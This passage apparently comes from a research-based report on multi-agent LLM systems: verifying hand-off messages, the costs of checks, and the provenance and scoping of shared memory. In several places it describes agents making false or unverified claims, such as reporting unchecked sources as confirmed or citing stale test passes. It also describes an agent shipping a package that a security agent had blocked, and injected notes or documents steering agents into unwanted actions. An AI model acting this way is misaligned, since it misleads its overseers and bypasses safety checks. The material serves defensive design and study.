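One remedy is to limit the private information given to the agent that writes the message. *1-2-3 Check* (2025) divides the work of summarizing a meeting among several agents. In one version, the first agent separates private from public information and passes on only the public part. The writer then can't reveal a secret unless the first agent mislabels it as public or the writer also receives the transcript. However, the writer may lack details it needs for an accurate summary.

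## How to check a message before using it

Agents rarely check each other's claims unless software makes them. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents working for different principals had to cooperate or negotiate. The agents used recent models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6. They sometimes repeated a calculation, but the researchers found no case where an agent opened a document or queried a source again to test another agent's factual claim. One agent reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions", although it had only another agent's quotations from those outlets. Software did much of the searching through the records and may have missed a few cases.

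The only checks in these runs were those the surrounding system enforced. A developer who wants agents to verify messages therefore has to build the checks into the hand-off.

### One message, five checks

In the Alder job, the extraction agent could send its premises figure in a message like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Sender and receiver | Extraction agent to analysis agent |
| Task | Alder cost report |
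| Claim | Premises cost £31 million |
| Period | Year to March 2026 |
| Source passage | Alder's accounts, page 14, "Premises" row |
| Method | Copied from the table, no calculation |
| What is unknown | Nothing |
| Request | Calculate the total and each cost's share |

Software can put the message through five checks before the analysis agent uses it.

| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | A forged, altered or repeated message | A mistake by the real sender |
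| Task and period | A figure for Birch, or for last year | A wrong figure with the right labels |
| Required fields | A missing year, or words in place of a number | A wrong number in the right format |
| Content | 31 where the accounts have 13 | A misprint in the accounts |
| Permission | A request to send Alder's costs to its bank | A permitted action based on a wrong figure |

This message passes the first three checks because it comes from the right agent, belongs to the right job and has an entry in every field. The entry for what is unknown is "nothing", which is valid even if the extraction agent was guessing at a blurred digit. The permission check barely applies, because adding up costs needs no approval, so only the content check can catch the 31.

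The simplest content check is to open page 14 and compare it with the message. If the accounts exist as text, the extraction agent can also copy the whole row into the message word for word. A short program can then confirm that the row is in the file and contains the number in the claim. For a scanned page, the program could add up the three extracted costs and compare the sum with the total in the accounts. The costs add up to 98 but the total in the accounts is 80, so at least one figure is wrong. Two neighbouring digits may have been swapped, because the difference is 18 and such a swap always changes a number by a multiple of nine.

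Reid and colleagues also suggest checking intermediate results for implausible values. If Alder's premises had cost £12 million the year before, a rule that flags changes of more than 50% would have flagged the £31 million figure. It would also have flagged a correct figure if renting a second factory had raised Alder's costs by that much.

### When a check fails

A gate can accept a message, reject it, or forward it with a note. In the design proposed in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), software between two agents returns a message to its sender if it breaks a firm rule, such as a deadline. If the message is valid but looks like a mistake, the software forwards it with a note. The receiver may ignore the note, so for serious errors the gate itself has to be able to stop the message. In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' scenarios, the agent in charge of a release shipped a software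 package even though a security agent had marked it as malicious with the word BLOCK.

*PCM* sorts claims into proven, unproven and failed. A separate service records what each agent does in a log that the agents can't edit. When an agent claims that the tests passed or that a person approved a refund, it attaches the relevant record, and the receiver's software checks the claim against the record in about a millisecond. A claim that rests only on the agent's own report is never classed as proven. The unproven category is useful because a receiver often has no evidence for or against a claim.

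The protocol's creator tested it on 926 messages, of which 712 contained a lie. It rejected 626 of the lies and let another 76 through marked as unproven. It accepted the remaining ten, in which the sender cited tests that had passed before someone changed the code. A receiver can guard against this by requiring evidence newer than the last change. The protocol also covers only a few kinds of recorded events. A log could prove that the extraction agent opened Alder's accounts, but not that it read the premises figure correctly.

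### What named fields achieve

In Reid and colleagues' flight example, the booking agent guessed the details that a plain sentence left out. With a structured hand-off, the assistant has to complete a form with fields for the departure airport, destination, date and cabin class. Two fields are empty, so the booking agent stops and asks the assistant to get the details from the traveller. It books the flight only when the form is complete.

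The form helps because a missing detail shows up as an empty field, while in a sentence the omission is easy to overlook. This works only if the sender leaves the field empty when it doesn't know the answer. If the assistant had guessed "business class", the form would have looked complete.

In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much structuring messages helps by itself. An orchestrator read a user's request, such as a set of conditions for paying suppliers, and passed the requirements to two workers and a final agent that made the decision. All four agents ran on Qwen3-8B, a small model. The orchestrator wrote the requirements as free text, as a structured list, or as a list that paired each requirement with an exact quotation from the request and a condition a program could test. In the last version, a program tested the final decision and allowed one repair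 attempt. The table shows the results without any attack.

| Hand-off | Correct decision | Decision broke a requirement | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 37.5% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Structured list | 43.8% | 56.2% | 0% |
| Quotations and tested conditions | 43.8% | 14.6% | 41.7% |

The structured list did only slightly better than free text. Testing the conditions removed most of the bad decisions but did not increase the number of correct ones. The system mostly made no decision in cases it would otherwise have got wrong. This helps a lot when the decision is a payment, but less when a person then has to do the work.

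The benefit also depends on the model. With gpt-oss-20b, decisions from the plain structured list broke a requirement 2.8% of the time, compared with 11.1% for the version with tested conditions. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether that difference could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to add the conditions when the model already does well without them. All the tasks were synthetic, with three settings and two requirements each.

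Strict formats can also cause failures, since a weak model may not follow them. *MASLab* (2025) analysed the failures of a multi-agent method running on Qwen-2.5-14B, an older model. Format errors caused 57% of the failures on a mathematics test and 53% of those on a general knowledge test.

### When to ask the sender

An empty field in a message is an obvious reason to ask a question. Other messages look complete but contain an ambiguous name or a number without its unit. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) built AgentAsk, a small model that reads each message at the hand-off and decides whether to ask a question, which agent to ask and what to say.

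The AgentAsk paper sorts the hand-off errors found in 824 logs of multi-agent runs into four types. The last column of the table comes from later tests of AgentAsk and shows how often one question was enough.

| Error | What goes wrong | Share of errors in the logs | One question was enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data gap | The message lacks a detail, such as a unit | 29.1% | 82.5% |
| Signal corruption | The message contains a wrong result | 36.8% | 75.4% |
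| Referential drift | Two agents use a name for different things | 27.3% | 58.3% |
| Capability gap | The receiver lacks the skill for the task | 6.8% | 49.5% |

"Enough" here means that AgentAsk didn't need to ask again at the same hand-off, not that the answer was right. If AgentAsk had asked the extraction agent to confirm Alder's premises cost, the agent could have replied "31", and that would have counted as enough.

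Too many questions would make the system slow and expensive, so Lin and colleagues trained AgentAsk in two stages. They first trained it to copy a stronger model's decisions about when to ask. They then trained it on whole tasks, with a reward that increased when a question made further questions unnecessary and when the final answer was correct, and decreased when it asked too often.

AgentAsk raised average accuracy by 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points in four multi-agent frameworks running on GPT-4o-mini, across five tests of mathematics, general knowledge and programming. When GPT-5 asked the questions instead, accuracy rose by 4.4 to 4.7 points. On one mathematics test, GPT-5's questions added 34% to the cost and 29% to the running time, compared with about 5% and 8% for AgentAsk.

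These results suggest that asking the sender a question is most useful when the sender has information that it left out of the message. If the sender may be wrong about something a document can settle, the receiver should check the document.

### Checks that test too little

A system can have a verifier and still miss the main requirement. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures in 1,642 records of multi-agent runs into 14 types. Poor verification accounted for 23.5% of the failures: the system stopped too early in 6.2%, checked nothing or only part of the work in 8.2%, and checked the work incorrectly in 9.1%. Another 6.8% came from agents that didn't ask for clarification.

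In one example, agents wrote a chess program. The verifier checked that the code compiled, but nobody checked whether the program followed the rules of chess. When Cemri and colleagues added a step that compared the finished work with the overall objective, success improved by 15.6% in one test.

Other improvements were smaller. According to *More Robust Multi-Agent Systems*, a summary of the study, better prompts raised the AG2 system's accuracy on mathematics problems from 84.3% to 89.0%. The prompts included a list of checks to complete before answering. Giving one agent the role of verifier had almost the same effect. In ChatDev, which writes software, the same kinds of changes raised accuracy from 89.6% to 90.3% and 91.5%. The researchers changed roles and instructions at the same time, so verification may account for only part of these gains.

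*Maat* (2026) matches some of the 14 types with fixed checks that a program can run at a hand-off. It pairs agents withholding information with a test for required fields, and agents ignoring each other's input with a test that names and amounts stay the same from one message to the next. The matching is conceptual. The checks would not have caught the chess error, because nobody had written down the rule for a program to test.

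### How independent the check is

A content check is more likely to catch an error if it doesn't depend on whatever led the sender to make it. The main kinds of check, from most to least independent, are:

1. **Running a test.** The result comes from the program or the outside world, so a fluent explanation can't change it.
2. **Recomputing from the source.** Code reads the original data and repeats the calculation.
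3. **A second model with the source.** It can find the right answer, but may misread the source in the same way as the sender.
4. **A second model without the source.** It can judge only whether the message is consistent and plausible.

The ranking assumes that someone other than the sender designs the test. An agent that overlooks a case when it writes a program will probably overlook it again when it writes the tests. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In the first, MiniMax-M2.5 had to find dates in a log file, and its program passed the tests it had written. A separate critic then tried a line in which the date came before the network address, and the program missed the date. In the second, Qwen3.7-Max translated an old accounting program into Python and checked it on valid and invalid transactions. The critic subtracted more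 money than an account held and found that the new program wrote a minus sign where the old one did not. After each review, the agent fixed the error and passed the official test.

Zhang and colleagues compared 17 ways of checking programming work done by seven models from 2026. In some, the agent had to check its own work again when it tried to finish. In others, a critic with a fresh context window received the task and the agent's changes, ran its own tests and reported back. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, and the total cost compared with no added check.

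| | Command-line tasks | Software repairs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same agent checks again (8 designs) | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | Up to 1.76 times |
| Separate critic (4 designs) | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00 to 1.25 times |

The critic gave better results for less money, partly because it ran on Qwen3.7-Plus, which is cheaper than most of the models it was checking. It always used that model and always started with a new context window, so the study can't separate the effect of the new context from that of a different model. The tests covered only about 30 tasks of each kind, with three attempts per task, so the averages over seven models are more reliable than the results for any one of them.

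Keeping the sender's claims from the critic might also help, since models tend to adopt answers they have read. In three of four comparisons, critics that worked from the task alone did 1.0 to 1.5 points better than critics that also considered the agent's claims. In the fourth, they did 2.2 points worse. For Alder, a cautious check would be to ask the second model for the premises cost on page 14, and only then compare its answer with the 31.

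Chen and colleagues compared how well a program and a model checked the same decisions. Of 61 decisions that broke one of the user's requirements, the program caught 78.7% and the model 59.0%. On 28 correct decisions, the program's false-alarm rate was 43 percentage points lower than the model's. With gpt-oss-20b, only four decisions broke a requirement, and the two methods did equally well.

The program missed a fifth of the violations because it tested the wrong conditions. Qwen3-8B had written those conditions, and it captured only 85% of the user's requirements correctly. When the researchers supplied correct conditions, no bad decision got through. When they instead planted one misleading line where the orchestrator would read it, the share of decisions that broke a requirement rose from 14.6% to 37.5%, and from 16.7% to 97.2% with gemma-4-12b. A check still depends on the sender if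 the sender wrote the rule, even when a program applies that rule perfectly.

### Errors that a judge shares with the sender

Models often make the same mistakes, so a judge may accept an error because it would have made it too. Let s be the share of the sender's errors that the judge shares, and e the share of the other errors that it catches. Its overall detection rate is then

d = (1 − s) · e

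If the judge shares 40% of the sender's errors and catches 75% of the rest, it catches 0.6 × 0.75 = 45% overall. A better prompt or several runs of the same judge might raise the 75%, but the overall rate can't exceed 60% unless the judge shares fewer of the sender's errors. The judge also can't identify which errors it shares, because it accepts those answers as correct.

Reid and colleagues therefore recommend using a different model when a language model does the verifying, though this lowers s only if the two models make different mistakes. If the source itself is wrong or out of date, as Monday's accounts were for Birch's rent, the judge needs another source.

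### Repair and harm

A reviewer can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, measured both repairs and harms in a chain of three agents that answered 673 multiple-choice questions about code, logic and school exams. A planner proposed an answer, an executor worked on the question with that answer in view, and a critic reviewed the result. An agent made a repair if it received a wrong answer and gave the right one, and a harm if it did the reverse.

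| Model and role | Repair | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, executor | 1.27% | 0.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, critic | 2.66% | 0.25% |
| Claude Sonnet, executor | 10.01% | 0.25% |
| Claude Sonnet, critic | 3.04% | 1.90% |
| GPT-4o, executor | 2.28% | 1.33% |
| GPT-4o, critic | 5.20% | 0.89% |

These rates are probably shares of all questions rather than of wrong answers, which would explain why the repair rates seem so low. In one chain, the GPT-4o planner got about 40% of the exam questions wrong, but only 9% of the final answers were wrong, so Claude and Gemini must have repaired most of its errors. If so, every model repaired more answers than it harmed in both roles.

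Barrak concludes that Gemini is a weak corrector and Claude is an excellent executor. The comparison isn't fair to Gemini, because it only followed Claude or itself as executor. One of Claude's three chains began with GPT-4o, the least accurate planner, so Claude had more errors to correct.

Barrak also compared simple chains with chains that validated each agent's output and passed it on in a fixed format. The comparison covered eight combinations of models for each type of question.

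| Questions | Worst change | Best change |
|---|---|---|
| Code | −0.78 points | +36.22 points |
| Exams | −2.28 points | +19.78 points |
| Logic | −0.10 points | +3.82 points |

Accuracy rose in 17 of the 24 comparisons, fell slightly in five and stayed the same in two. The largest gain came from a chain of three Claude agents, which went from 61.4% to 97.6% on code questions.

The hand-offs can't explain most of that gain. Claude answered only 53.5% of these questions correctly on its own, but as planner in the validated chains it was already right 96% of the time before it passed anything on. Barrak probably gave the planner different instructions, or the software read its answers more reliably. The exam questions are better evidence for the later steps. On those, GPT-4o was right about 60% of the time as planner, and a validated chain of three GPT-4o agents was right 77% of the time,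 compared with 57% for the simple chain.

Validated chains cost two to three times as much as a single model. The best of them beat Gemini alone by only about one point on exams and logic, and did not beat it on code. A developer with access to a much stronger model may therefore gain more from using it for the first step than from adding reviewers to a weak one.

### When a check is worth its cost

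A check costs money every time it runs, and it sometimes stops a correct message. It is worth running if the loss it prevents is larger on average than these two costs:

p · d · L > c + (1 − p) · f · R

Here p is the chance that the message is wrong, d is the share of wrong messages that the check catches, and L is the loss from using a wrong message. The loss from running the check is c, f is the share of correct messages that it wrongly flags, and R is the loss from dealing with a false alarm.

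Suppose 5% of messages are wrong, and a check that costs $1 per message catches 75% of them but also flags 2% of correct messages. If each false alarm takes $50 of someone's time, checking costs an average of $1 + 0.95 × 0.02 × $50 = $1.95 per message.

| Loss from a wrong message | Average loss prevented | Average cost | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $75.00 | $1.95 | Yes |
| $20 | $0.75 | $1.95 | No |

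The check saves money when a wrong message would cost more than $52. False alarms can raise that threshold considerably. The attention-based filter that He and colleagues built caught 91% of false messages but also flagged 33% of true ones. With those rates and the same costs, the threshold would be about $370.

The rule assumes that every wrong message causes the same loss and that catching an error prevents all of it. The second assumption often overstates the benefit of checking. In Singh and Pawar's chain, when the gates caught a wrong figure, a third of the reports contained neither that figure nor the right one. If a caught error still leads to a delay or an incomplete report, L should include only the part of the loss that the check avoids. For a second check, p and d should describe only the errors that the first one missed.

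The chance of error, p, is usually the hardest number to find. In Barrak's study, planners' error rates ranged from 0.8% for Gemini on code to 40.5% for GPT-4o on exams. With everything else in the example unchanged, the check pays for itself above about $340 at the lower rate and about $5 at the higher one. An average from another model or kind of task is therefore a poor guide to p.

The accounting firm could estimate p by having a person compare a random sample of extracted figures with the accounts. If five of 100 figures were wrong, the true error rate would probably be between about 2% and 11%. With the costs above, that puts the threshold between about $23 and $130. The firm wouldn't need an exact rate to decide to check a premises figure that might send Alder looking for new buildings. It would need a new sample after changing the model or taking on a client with a different kind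 of accounts.

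## How to record origin and keep tasks apart

The note "round to the nearest million" would pass most of the checks in the previous section, because it is a genuine request from Alder. The fault occurred when the accounting firm's software retrieved the note for the Birch job. To prevent that, the software has to either record who each note applies to and check this before using it, or block the Birch job from accessing Alder's material.

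### One note from writing to deletion

Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, divide the life of a stored entry into six phases: writing, storing, retrieving, acting on it, sharing it, and forgetting it or undoing its effects. An entry can go wrong in one phase and do harm in another, so its record has to last as long as the entry does. For the rounding note, the record could look like this:

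| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Author | Alder's finance director, through the writing agent |
| Task | Alder's cost reports |
| Evidence | The director's message of 3 March 2026 |
| Permitted readers | Alder and the accounting firm |
| Valid until | 31 March 2027 |

Software should fill in as many fields as it can, because it has a record of which client's job is open, while a model would have to infer it. The task field is the hardest to fill in, since a single remark may not show how widely it applies. For example, *Agent memory*, an overview from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), notes that a user's choice of Python for one prototype doesn't establish a permanent preference.

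When the writing agent starts Birch's report, the software excludes every note that belongs to another task or that Birch may not read, then searches the rest. It then checks whether each note it finds is still valid. The newest note isn't always the best one. AAIF warns that a recent guess should not override an older decision that someone approved. A note can also become wrong before it expires. Birch's rent, for example, went from unpaid to paid within a day. An agent about to make a payment therefore needs to check the source again, even if the note hasn't expired.

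If Alder withdraws the rule, the software has to find the note and everything agents based on it, such as a report template that still rounds to the nearest million.

### Expiry marks that nobody enforces

Some memory systems mark an outdated entry as invalid but keep it, so that people can later see what an agent knew at the time. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether the mark stops agents from using the entry. In each of nine scenarios, they gave five memory systems an old company policy and its replacement. In one scenario, the old policy let a single reviewer approve a software release, and the new one did not. Nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Grok-4, then chose between a safe action and one that only the old policy allowed.

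Graphiti returned both policies, and so did mem0 after the researchers switched off its filter. Both systems ranked the old policy first every time. The table combines their results.

| Defence | Agent followed the old policy |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Instruction to disregard outdated facts | 37.2% |
| Filter on the agent's chosen action | 18.1% |
| Filter on marked entries before the agent reads them | 0% |

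The instruction achieved little because the agent received the text of both policies without the marks, so it couldn't tell which one was outdated. The filter on actions had an unrealistic advantage because the researchers gave it the text of the old policies. The 43.1% is an average over very different scenarios. Agents followed the old policy 81.0% of the time when nothing else in the prompt contradicted it, and 12.9% when a separate rule forbade the action.

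mem0's default filter did withhold marked entries, so Shen and colleagues go too far in concluding that no system enforces these marks by default. Missing marks are a more serious problem. When the systems had to infer from ordinary text that one policy replaced another, Graphiti marked the old policy in four of the nine scenarios, Zep in six, and the other three systems in none. Zep also hides its marks from the applications that use it, so they can't filter by them.

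Software can look for contradictions instead, but it must then determine which entry is older. An early version of a guard by Shen and colleagues inferred this from the order of the search results. On a system without dates, it withheld the new policy and kept the old one, which raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%. The final version keeps both entries and reports the conflict.

A correction can also fail to get into memory at all. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested MemClaw, a commercial memory service that rejects near-duplicates. A correction from "Premises cost £31 million" to "Premises cost £13 million" is a near-duplicate. The service rejected 206 of 400 entries before checking them for contradictions. In all 90 cases where both versions got in, it replaced the old one. The test texts were unusually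 alike, so the service may reject real corrections less often.

### How labels pass through summaries

*Forget the Lineage* (2026) gives an example of how one fact spreads. On Monday, Alice tells an agent her new door code. That evening, the agent writes a summary of the day and a separate note that Alice has a new code. On Tuesday, it uses the summary to write a weekly profile. To be sure of deleting the code, software has to deal with all four texts, although the agent did not look at Alice's message when it wrote the profile.

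Software can find these texts only if each one lists what the agent wrote it from. Together, the lists form the text's lineage. In the design that Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *ClawMMU*, propose, a summary also inherits restrictions from its lineage, and agents may use it only where they may use all of its inputs. If the inputs have permitted readers R₁ to Rₙ, the summary's permitted readers are

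R = R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ

The accounting firm may read both Alder's and Birch's accounts, but Alder and Birch may each read only their own, so only the firm may read a summary of both.

The summary also gets the lowest authority level among its inputs. Web pages and tool results have the lowest level of all, so a model may read them but can't use them to justify an action. Anything the model writes gets the same level, because hidden instructions could have influenced it. Suppose an agent saves a note based on a forged invoice that gives a new bank account. Neither the note nor any later summary of it can justify a payment until the owner approves it.

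Each source also has a counter, which starts at 0 and increases when the owner withdraws or corrects the source. A summary stores the counter value of each of its sources. If the owner reports the invoice as forged, the invoice's counter changes to 1. The summary still contains a 0, so the software treats the summary as untrusted the next time an agent retrieves it. This works even for copies that nobody could have found and deleted. ClawMMU is only a design so far, and nobody has measured how often its restrictions would block ordinary work.

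*Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (2026) applies a similar idea to company databases. Users can see a stored result only if they could have produced it from data they are allowed to read. The extra records took up four to eight times as much storage. The method covers only named data columns, and only when the system logs their use. It also needs a reasonably complete record of where the data came from.

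### Where the origin gets lost

In one test of MemClaw, Margalit and colleagues stored 50 chains of four notes and could trace every chain back to its start, with the right author at each step. But their test program supplied MemClaw with the link from each new note to the earlier one it came from. An agent may have read 20 entries before it writes a note, and software then has to identify which of them influenced the note.

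Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, give each link a weight w between 0 and 1 for how strongly an older entry influenced the new one. Every entry also has a distrust level t, from 0 for the user's own text to 3 for outside material. The new entry takes the highest level among the entries that influenced it by more than a threshold τ:

t(new) = max t(old), over all links with w > τ

If no link exceeds the threshold, the new entry counts as trusted. Suppose an agent summarises a web page, then summarises the summary, and so on. A second model estimates the influence at each step, and its confidence drops each time, so the weights fall from 0.9 to 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the fifth summary counts as trusted, even if it still contains an instruction from the page. Assigning a weight of 1 to every entry the agent has just read avoids this, but it labels many harmless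 notes as untrusted.

The origin also disappears if an agent saves a note without declaring what it read. A stricter setting refuses sensitive actions based on notes with no recorded source. In an analysis of four legitimate tasks, this setting would have blocked one, in which the user had stored an instruction directly. *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that lineage systems assume links never form a loop, but agents that delegate to each other can create one. For example, one agent's note may feed another's summary, which then updates the first note.

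Ouyang and Hou tested three attacks, all of which succeeded without a defence. Signatures alone stopped only one, because a trusted party had signed the harmful note in the other two. MemLineage stopped all three. The agents in these tests followed scripts, so the results show that the rules work as designed, but not how real models behave. In a small live test with gpt-5.3-codex, an outside document led the agent to request an unwanted email in five of 20 trials. With MemLineage, no unwanted email was sent in any of 20 trials.

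An incomplete lineage does less harm when the aim is to correct conclusions. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (Chae, Luo and colleagues, 2026), agents running gpt-5.6-luna and a DeepSeek model answered yes-or-no questions and saved the answers. Accuracy on later questions was 90.7% when the researchers corrected a fact but left an outdated conclusion in memory, and 99.6% when they removed the conclusion.

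They then had a model link each conclusion only to the entries that supported it. In the longest chains, these links reached only about half of everything derived from a corrected fact. But at every chain length, they reached at least 95% of the conclusions that had become wrong, compared with about two thirds for the same number of random links. Many conclusions remain true after a correction. For example, if a company counts as "high-cost" when either its premises or its staff costs exceed a limit, and both do, correcting the premises figure changes nothing. In another test, where each step was a lookup that depended on the one before, almost every link mattered.

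This shortcut wouldn't be safe for deleting Alice's door code, because a text that the software fails to reach could still contain the code, whether or not its conclusions are right.

### Filtering by audience before the model reads

Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, applies labels before the model reads anything. The method is for an assistant that talks to its owner and the owner's contacts, in private and in groups:

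1. When the assistant records a fact, software attaches its audience, which is everyone in that conversation.
2. When a new message arrives, the software gets the list of people in the current conversation from the messaging channel.
3. If the list is missing or inconsistent, the software assumes that anyone could be reading and allows only public facts.
4. Otherwise, it admits a fact only if everyone in the current conversation belongs to that fact's audience.
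5. It builds the prompt from the admitted facts and then calls the model.

If V is the set of current viewers and A is the fact's audience, the condition in step 4 is

V ⊆ A

which means that every member of V is also in A. Suppose a partner at the accounting firm uses such an assistant. The last three columns show whether a fact enters the prompt in each conversation.

| Fact | Audience | Partner and Birch | Partner, Alder and Birch | Partner alone |
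|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's rounding rule | Partner, Alder | No | No | Yes |
| Birch's rent | Partner, Birch | Yes | No | Yes |
| Date of a joint meeting | Partner, Alder, Birch | Yes | Yes | Yes |

When the assistant talks to Birch's owner, the model can't reveal Alder's private facts because they aren't in its context window. Nobody has to rely on the model to withhold them, as in the meeting summaries described earlier.

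The last column shows that the rule prevents disclosure but not contamination. If the partner alone asks for Birch's report, Alder's rounding rule enters the prompt because the partner is allowed to read it. Keeping the rounding rule out also requires a task label.

Liu tested the method on 79 invented scenarios. The prompts included every permitted fact and no forbidden ones. The software fell back to public facts in all 16 cases that called for it. As Liu acknowledges, the absence of forbidden facts follows from the rule itself, so it doesn't measure how well the system would resist real attackers. The test is more useful as a check that the software applies the rule everywhere. The assistant had three stores: recent messages, long-term summaries, and a graph of people and things. Some summaries in the graph mixed facts from several audiences without recording which came from where, so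 the software withheld them from everyone but the owner.

MemClaw's developers missed a route. When an agent requested an entry by its identifier, the service checked that the agent belonged to the right customer but not to the right team, so an agent could read another team's entries. The operator fixed this the day after the measurement, and in a retest the service refused all 36 forbidden requests.

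Liu's method also relies on the channel to name the participants correctly, and it sometimes blocks harmless facts. If Alder and Birch have separately told the partner the same thing, the assistant still can't use it in a joint conversation. If someone plants a false fact in a conversation, it can still reach the people who were in it, including the owner.

### Warnings in the prompt

A simpler approach is to leave the stored text in the prompt and warn the model that another agent wrote it and that it may be out of date. Argha describes this approach in *Trustworthy Context Is Untrusted By Default*, a talk from the software company Arcade.dev. In controlled tests, such warnings reduced one kind of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%. The talk's abstract doesn't identify the model, the number of tests or the kind of contamination, so these figures are a weak guide to how well warnings would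 work elsewhere.

In Shen and colleagues' tests, an instruction to disregard outdated facts had a much smaller effect than Arcade.dev's warning. For one model, Gemma 3 27B, the rate of unsafe actions rose from 38.9% to 43.3%. The wording may be partly responsible, because Arcade.dev's warning described where the stored text came from, while Shen and colleagues' instruction left the model to work out which policy was outdated.

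Even in Arcade.dev's tests, more than a third of the contamination remained. AAIF calls the result "a large improvement and a terrible security boundary". Besides the warning, Argha's proposed system records who wrote each note and when, rates the risk of each change to memory, and stores a fingerprint of the files that a note refers to. If a file changes, its fingerprint no longer matches, so the software can flag the note as possibly outdated.

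### Separate windows and values the model never reads

A separate context window for each task and client keeps out old conversation without anyone having to judge each sentence. In ClawMMU's design, software builds each window for one owner and one scope, and combines material from two scopes only if the owner allows it. The accounting firm would start Birch's report in a new window with Birch's files and notes. The agent would have to reread some general material, but in Wisznia and colleagues' tests of unrelated tasks, Qwen3-8B solved more new tasks with fresh sessions.

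Within one job, helper agents that return only a result keep their searches out of the main agent's context window. If a helper includes the page number with a figure, software can check the figure without loading the whole search into that window.

Some steps don't require the model to read the data. The writing agent could produce the instruction "insert Birch's rent in row 2", and ordinary software would copy in the number. Because the model never reads the accounts, it can't repeat their figures or be influenced by text hidden in them, but it also can't notice that the rent looks wrong.

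Related systems let software track values and restrict their use. According to Margalit and colleagues, CaMeL attaches an origin and permissions to each value and checks them when the agent calls a tool. Fides labels data by confidentiality and integrity, and its planner enforces the labels. Neither fully solves the memory problem. Hu and colleagues point out that CaMeL's checks cover only a single run, and Ouyang and Hou point out that Fides's labels are lost when an agent saves a derived note.

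Ouyang and Hou measured how many legitimate actions such controls prevent. They tested 13 in which the context window contained both trusted and untrusted material, such as a genuine bill and an outsider's note with a different bank account. When the software refused every action that had untrusted text in the window, it completed none of the 13. When it checked the origin of each value, it completed nine and still blocked every value the attacker had supplied. If a trusted record contained the right value, the software used that instead.

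They also ran six banking tests with gpt-5.3-codex, each with an attack hidden in the data. The agent completed the user's task in two of the six without a defence, in four when software refused suspicious values, and in five when the software could replace them. The replacements came from the test's answers, so a real system would need an equally reliable record to do as well.

### When agents need a shared history

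Alder and Birch never need each other's history, but developers disagree about whether agents working on the same job should share theirs. Cognition, a company that makes a programming agent, argued in a 2025 essay that agents without a shared history make conflicting decisions. For example, one agent might prepare Alder's tables in thousands of pounds while another writes the text in millions. Either unit would be fine, but using both makes the report confusing. An agent's final answer rarely lists every choice it made, so the orchestrator may not notice the conflict.

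Anthropic's research system from the same year, described earlier, gave its workers separate context windows and clearly outperformed a single agent. The company didn't compare it with a team whose agents shared their history, so the result shows that separate windows can work for research, but not that they caused the gain.

Anthropic has also described the limits of dividing work. In an experiment by its Frontier Red Team, one group of agents coordinated its search for security flaws, while other agents searched areas assigned in advance. The coordinating agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic expects this sort of coordination to become more common than uncoordinated searching. But an agent that missed a flaw in this experiment didn't directly spoil another's work. Anthropic says coordination gets much harder when agents depend on each other's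 work, as they do in large software projects. The two companies' views on that kind of work are closer than the dispute suggests.

In Kim and colleagues' tests, dividing the work helped with financial analysis but hurt performance in the Minecraft planning game. Choi and colleagues' shopping agents needed a record of their earlier purchases. None of these studies gave the same team the same tasks with and without a shared history, so they support both views only indirectly.

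Agents can also share decisions without sharing everything. Before dividing up Alder's report, the orchestrator could settle the units, the period and the cost categories, and put them in every worker's context window. This covers only the decisions it foresees, so a worker that has to decide whether a service charge counts as a premises cost needs to ask the orchestrator or record its choice where the others will read it. The shared list of decisions needs the same labels as any other memory, or "use millions" could end up in Birch's report again.
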